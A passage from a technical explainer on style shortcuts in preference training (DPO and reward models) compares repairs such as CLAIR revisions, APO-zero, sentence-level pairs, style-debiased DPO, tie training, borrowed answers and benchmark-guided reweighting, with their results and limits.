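| Stronger Preferred | DPO | −5.00 | −3.10 | −2.89 |
| Stronger Preferred | APO-zero | −1.70 | −4.85 | +0.89 |
| Two target-model answers, judged | DPO | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.98 |
| Two target-model answers, judged | APO-zero | +4.65 | +5.35 | +5.51 |
| Two target-model answers, judged | APO-down | +3.65 | +4.25 | +7.63 |
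| Two UltraFeedback answers, judged | DPO | +1.10 | +4.30 | +2.94 |

With DPO, the revisions did about 6 points better than the fresh GPT-4 answers on the June questions and 8 points better on the August ones. With supervised fine-tuning, the fresh answers did better, raising the August score by 5.05 points, compared with 2.70 for the revisions. Their weaker DPO results therefore came from pairing them with the target model's answers, not from their quality.

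D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the result to DPO learning from any difference between the two responses, including the many in Stronger Preferred that have nothing to do with quality. That fits the style shortcut, but the squeezing effect could also contribute, because the fresh answers share less text with the target model's own answers than the revisions do.

The evidence that revision beats on-policy sampling is weaker. With DPO, pairs of judged answers from the target model did better than CLAIR on all three tests. CLAIR led on MixEval-Hard only with APO-zero, by 3 points on the June version and 0.6 on the August version, and the judged pairs still led on AlpacaEval. All of these scores are also inflated, because each comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen using the test itself. Averaged over all checkpoints, the gains for CLAIR with APO-zero were still the highest, at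 2.93 and 4.39 points.

### What APO-zero changes

APO-zero is a version of anchored preference optimization, the second proposal in the same paper. For a response $a$, let $s(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$, which measures how far training has changed its probability. DPO's loss depends only on $s(c) - s(r)$. APO-zero treats the two responses separately:

$$L_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(s(c)\big) + \sigma\big(s(r)\big)$$

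Suppose one model has $s(c) = 1$ and $s(r) = -1$, and another has $s(c) = -1$ and $s(r) = -3$. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the DPO loss is 0.13 for both. But under the second model, the chosen response is less likely than it was before training. The APO-zero loss is −0.46 for the first model and −0.22 for the second, so minimising it favours the first.

This guards against likelihood displacement and is useful when the chosen response is better than anything the target model would write. APO-down lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers that of the rejected one more. It suits pairs whose chosen response is worse than the target model's usual answers. Neither version addresses style differences, and APO-zero didn't fix the problem with Stronger Preferred.

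CLAIR doesn't remove the style cue either. The revision and the original shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 39% for two answers from the target model and 24% for the pairs in Stronger Preferred. GPT-4's "minimal" revisions were therefore only slightly closer to the original than a second sample would have been. GPT-4 also made all the changes, and always on the chosen side, so any trace of its style still predicts the label. CLAIR and Stronger Preferred had very similar training curves, so a developer couldn't have told from them that the test results went in opposite directions.

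### Telling the error writer to match the style

An easier approach is to ask the model that writes the errors to imitate the correct answers. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*. Claude 3 Sonnet read batches of correct answers, listed features such as tone and length, and merged the lists into a short set of guidelines. Six models then followed those guidelines to write false answers for three sets of conversations. The researchers used these answers to train detectors of false answers. This training is supervised, but it carries the same risk of a shortcut.

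The guidelines brought the false answers only 7% to 12% closer to the correct ones, by an average of three measures of text distance. Some distance should remain, because the errors include irrelevant and nonsensical replies. But the detectors' results don't show clearly that the style cue became weaker either. The table gives F1 scores:

| Errors used for training | Tested on errors from other generators | Tested on other sets of conversations |
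|---|---|---|
| With style guidelines | 0.846 | 0.867 |
| Without style guidelines | 0.867 | 0.824 |
| With guidelines, several generators mixed | 0.878 | 0.858 |

With the guidelines, the detectors did slightly worse on errors from unfamiliar generators, which suggests that the guidelines didn't remove each generator's quirks. Mixing generators helped more. The gain on other conversations is encouraging, though it could have come from errors that were harder to spot for reasons other than style. Xie and colleagues didn't test whether a classifier limited to style features could still separate the two sets.

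### Pairs that diverge at one sentence

Two responses match most closely when they share the same opening. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *HII-DPO* to stop image models from describing objects that aren't there. They masked an object in a photo, such as the sink in a bathroom, and kept the photo if the target model still mentioned the object in at least five of ten descriptions. The target model then described these photos sentence by sentence. An object detector checked each sentence, and the researchers looked for places where the same opening led to both an accurate sentence and a false one.

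The shared opening has the same log-probability in both responses, so it cancels in the DPO loss, and only the sentences that differ can affect the margin. Because the target model writes both responses, these pairs also avoid source mismatch and most policy mismatch.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of descriptions with a false object fell from 52.7% to 4.0% on the Object HalBench test. With HA-DPO, in which GPT-4 rewrites both responses, the share was 37.0%. Most of that difference doesn't depend on the masked photos, since SENTINEL, an earlier method that also works sentence by sentence, reached 5.5% without them. The shared opening may not explain the difference either, because another method without one reached 5.6%. Scores on general questions about images changed little.

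This repair works only where something can check individual sentences. The detector covered 80 kinds of object, and most preference data has no equivalent check. A small cue can also remain in the last sentence. A sentence that names no objects can't name a false one, so the chosen sentences may be vaguer on average, and the target model could learn to say less.

### Cancelling the style gradient

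Style-debiased DPO leaves the text as it is and swaps the labels of pairs whose rejected response is in fact correct. Yamamoto and Kawahara derive the weight that cancels the style gradient from an assumption about the margin. They write the margin of pair $i$ as

$$\Delta_i = F_i + S$$

where $F_i$ comes from the factual difference between the responses and $S$ from their difference in style. $S$ has no subscript because the method assumes that every pair has the same style difference. That is plausible in their data, where all the chosen responses follow one template and the target model writes all the rejected ones.

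At the start of training every margin is zero, so every pair pushes equally hard. Suppose the rejected response is wrong in a share $p$ of the $N$ pairs. Those $Np$ pairs push the target model towards the chosen style. The other $N(1-p)$ pairs, once swapped and given weight $w$, push it the other way. The two cancel when

$$Np - wN(1-p) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With five pairs, two of which have a wrong rejected response, $p$ is 2/5 and $w$ is 2/3. If each difference in style or fact counts as one unit, the total pushes are:

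| Treatment of the three pairs with a correct rejected response | Push towards the chosen style | Push towards correct facts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them (ordinary DPO) | 5 | 2 |
| Drop them | 2 | 2 |
| Swap them, with weight 2/3 | 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0 | 2 |

The method relies on a judge to decide which rejected responses are correct. If the judge misses the error in one of the three incorrect responses, training favours that error and the push towards correct facts is 2 − 2/3, or 1.33, compared with 3 under ordinary DPO. On multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, the test about long stories, GPT-5 mini found errors in about 11% of rejected responses when it compared them only with the reference answers. It found errors in 33% when it could also read the story and the scoring rule was somewhat stricter. The corresponding weights are 0.12 and 0.49, so a weak judge can change the training considerably.

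### Results and limits of the cancellation

The 3-point gain on QuALITY depended on the training settings. At twice the learning rate, style-debiased DPO peaked at 56.6%, barely above the starting accuracy, and fell to 50.6% by the end of training.

The results on AToKE, the test of facts that change over time, were much clearer. Accuracy on questions about the newer fact was 89% before preference training, 62% after ordinary DPO and 99% with the style gradient cancelled. For the older fact, the figures were 88%, 86% and 98%. The pattern was the same for two other base models. The test questions cover the same facts as the training pairs and use similar templates, so the scores measure recall of trained facts, not accuracy in general.

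The cancellation is exact only at the start of training. In the two-feature example, the margin on pairs with a real error grows with the correctness weight, so their gradients shrink. The swapped pairs have no factual difference, so they keep lowering the style weight. By the time the correctness weight reaches 1, the style weight is about −0.2 and still falling. Training for too long therefore replaces a bias toward the chosen style with a bias against it.

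Yamamoto and Kawahara saw a severe case of this in early runs. Every chosen response ended the same way, and about two-thirds of the pairs were swapped, so training made that ending less likely. The target model lost the ability to stop and repeated itself. They fixed this by leaving the end-of-text token out of the loss, but 14% of answers still ran on to the length limit by the end of training.

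The method can also fail from the start if the style difference isn't the same in every pair. Suppose there are 100 multiple-choice questions and 100 open questions, each type with its own style difference, and the rejected response is wrong for 20 of the multiple-choice questions and 60 of the open ones. Overall $p$ is 0.4 and $w$ is 2/3. The push on style is then 20 − 80 × 2/3, or −33, for multiple choice and 60 − 40 × 2/3, or +33, for open questions. These add up to zero, but a model that recognises the question type can still learn both biases. Separate weights of 0.25 for multiple choice and 1.5 for open questions would make each push zero.

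The error rates for the two question types were almost identical in the QuALITY data, so this problem barely arose. It would be harder to avoid in a dataset like UltraFeedback, where 17 models wrote the responses and the style difference varies from pair to pair.

### Adding ties

Tie training also uses pairs that differ only in style, but labels them at random. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. The developer adds ties, which are pairs of equally good responses, and marks each response as chosen half the time. If $m$ is the margin between the two responses, the average loss on a tie is

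$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\big]$$

This is lowest when $m$ is zero, so ties penalise a preference for either style. The developer doesn't have to know which style the model favours or how the styles differ.

In the two-feature example, adding one tie for every ordinary pair makes the style weight settle near 0.59 instead of growing without limit, while the correctness weight keeps growing. A correct answer in the rejected style therefore eventually outscores a wrong answer in the chosen style. With ten ties per pair, the style weight settles near 0.08. It never reaches zero, because the pairs with a failed error still push it up and the ties only counteract that push.

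Some ties aren't worth training on, because the gradient of the tie loss, $\frac{1}{2}\tanh(m/2)$, is zero if the model is already indifferent between the two responses. In the follow-up *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore train a model on the ordinary pairs first, then use it to pick the ties with the largest margins $m$. In one experiment, they added emojis to pairs from a safety dataset, usually more of them to the safe response, and made ties by pairing the safe response with a copy that had no emojis. On test pairs with the emoji pattern reversed, a small Llama model ranked 68.4% correctly after training with 500 ties chosen by margin, compared with 59.3% for 500 random ties.

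Emojis are easy to delete without changing an answer's quality. For differences in tone or phrasing, someone has to judge whether two responses are equally good, and that judge may be biased. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* concedes this point in its discussion. If the best available judge only measures how good a response looks on careful inspection, tie training can't get the model beyond that standard, but it can still reduce the influence of cues that fool a more hurried judge.

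### Borrowing answers from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for a judge by reusing responses from elsewhere in the dataset. (*RM-Bench* is by a different group.) For each prompt, the method borrows the chosen and rejected responses of two other prompts and adds two kinds of pair:

- One of the prompt's own responses against a borrowed one. The prompt's own response always wins, even if it was originally the rejected one. There are eight such pairs.
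- Two borrowed responses, labelled as a tie. There are six of these.

For the prompt about Australia's capital, "Great question! That would be Sydney!" would now beat a well-written answer about the Danube, so a response in the rejected style wins. Suppose one generator wrote every chosen response and another wrote every rejected one. The first generator's style wins in the original pair. Among the eight new pairs with a winner, each style beats the other twice, and the styles match in the remaining four. Always picking the first generator's style would now identify the winner in three of the five pairs with different styles, whereas without the new pairs it would always be right.

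Liu and colleagues tested this by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in a training set of about 700,000 pairs. They trained one reward model with the extra pairs and one without, then had each pick the best of 8 or 64 answers, some of which had the same phrase added at random. An ideal reward model would pick answers with the phrase about as often as they occur. If 5% of answers had the phrase, a model that always favoured it would pick it 96% of the time from 64 answers, because that is how often at least one of them would have it. At every rate they tried, the model trained with the extra pairs picked the phrase less often than the model trained without them.

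On the original data, without the planted phrase, the extra pairs raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on the harder chat pairs rose by 14 points, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The fall isn't surprising, since the new pairs teach a reward model to recognise relevance rather than correctness. The style cue also remains as reliable as before when both answers are relevant, which is the comparison that matters most, so a reward model could still use style to choose between them.

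The ties made little difference, although they should help with this because they penalise a preference between styles directly. Leaving them out lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 52.5% to 51.7% and slightly raised the score on another chat benchmark.

### Reweighting pairs to meet a target

*Patterning in Practice* starts from a benchmark that already separates style from correctness. The researchers trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and then sampled many slightly altered versions of it. For each training pair $j$ and each part $i$ of RM-Bench, they computed a "susceptibility":

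$$\chi_{ij} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the loss on that part of the benchmark, $\ell_j$ is the loss on the training pair, and $L$ is the average training loss. If versions that do well on a training pair also tend to do well on RM-Bench's hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should lower the loss on those hard pairs.

The researchers then chose a target, such as a higher loss on easy pairs and a lower one on hard pairs, and solved for the training weights that should produce it. With their main target, about 5% of the weights came out negative, and they swapped the labels of those pairs. Retraining from the beginning gave these accuracies, averaged over five runs:

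| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Main target (three losses) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Finer target (fifteen losses) | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The main target reduced the gap between easy and hard pairs from 45 points to 17, but accuracy on normal pairs, whose two answers have the same style, fell slightly. The reward model became much less biased towards long, formatted answers but no better at identifying correct ones. On coding, accuracy on hard pairs barely changed. On safety prompts that a model should answer rather than refuse, accuracy on normal pairs fell from 92% to 75%.

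The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, so part of the gain on hard pairs follows from that choice. Accuracy fell on RewardBench 2, which is a fairer check, although the researchers also consulted it when choosing targets. Training weights computed with the 9B model also reduced the bias in the 2B and 27B versions of Gemma, so the weights seem to capture something about the data.

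### What each repair needs and what it leaves

| Repair | What the developer needs | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | A stronger model to revise answers | The reviser's style on every chosen response |
| Style guidelines for the error writer | A set of correct answers to imitate | Any trait the guidelines miss |
| Shared opening (HII-DPO) | A way to check single sentences | Cues inside the last sentence |
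| Style-debiased DPO | A judge of correctness, usually with a reference answer | Style differences that vary between pairs, and a reversed bias after long training |
| Tie training | Pairs known to be equally good | A reduced preference for the style, and the judge's own biases |
| Borrowed answers (RRM) | Only the existing pairs | The style cue between two relevant answers |
| Reweighting to a target | A benchmark that varies style and correctness separately | Any bias the benchmark doesn't measure |

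None of these methods requires a complete list of the style differences, which is their main advantage over matching length or format. Most require some knowledge of response quality instead. Style-debiased DPO requires the most, because a wrong judgment of quality makes training favour an error. A mistake in tie training does less harm because, if one response in a supposed tie is better, random labels weaken the preference for it but don't reverse it.

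The choice of repair depends on the task. In mathematics or factual questions, a developer can find the rejected responses that are correct and swap them or turn them into ties. Advice and creative writing often have no reference answer, so the judge would be another language model with its own stylistic biases. CLAIR and borrowed answers can still be used for these tasks, but neither checks that the chosen response is more accurate.

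CLAIR and HII-DPO start from the target model's own answers, so a developer has to build new pairs for each new target. Borrowed answers and benchmark weights can be reused, but the two studies that used them applied them to reward models. A repaired reward model still has to score fresh answers to benefit a target model. Liu and colleagues had Gemma write five answers to each prompt, scored them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. This also removed the source mismatch from the final pairs, because both answers came from the target model.
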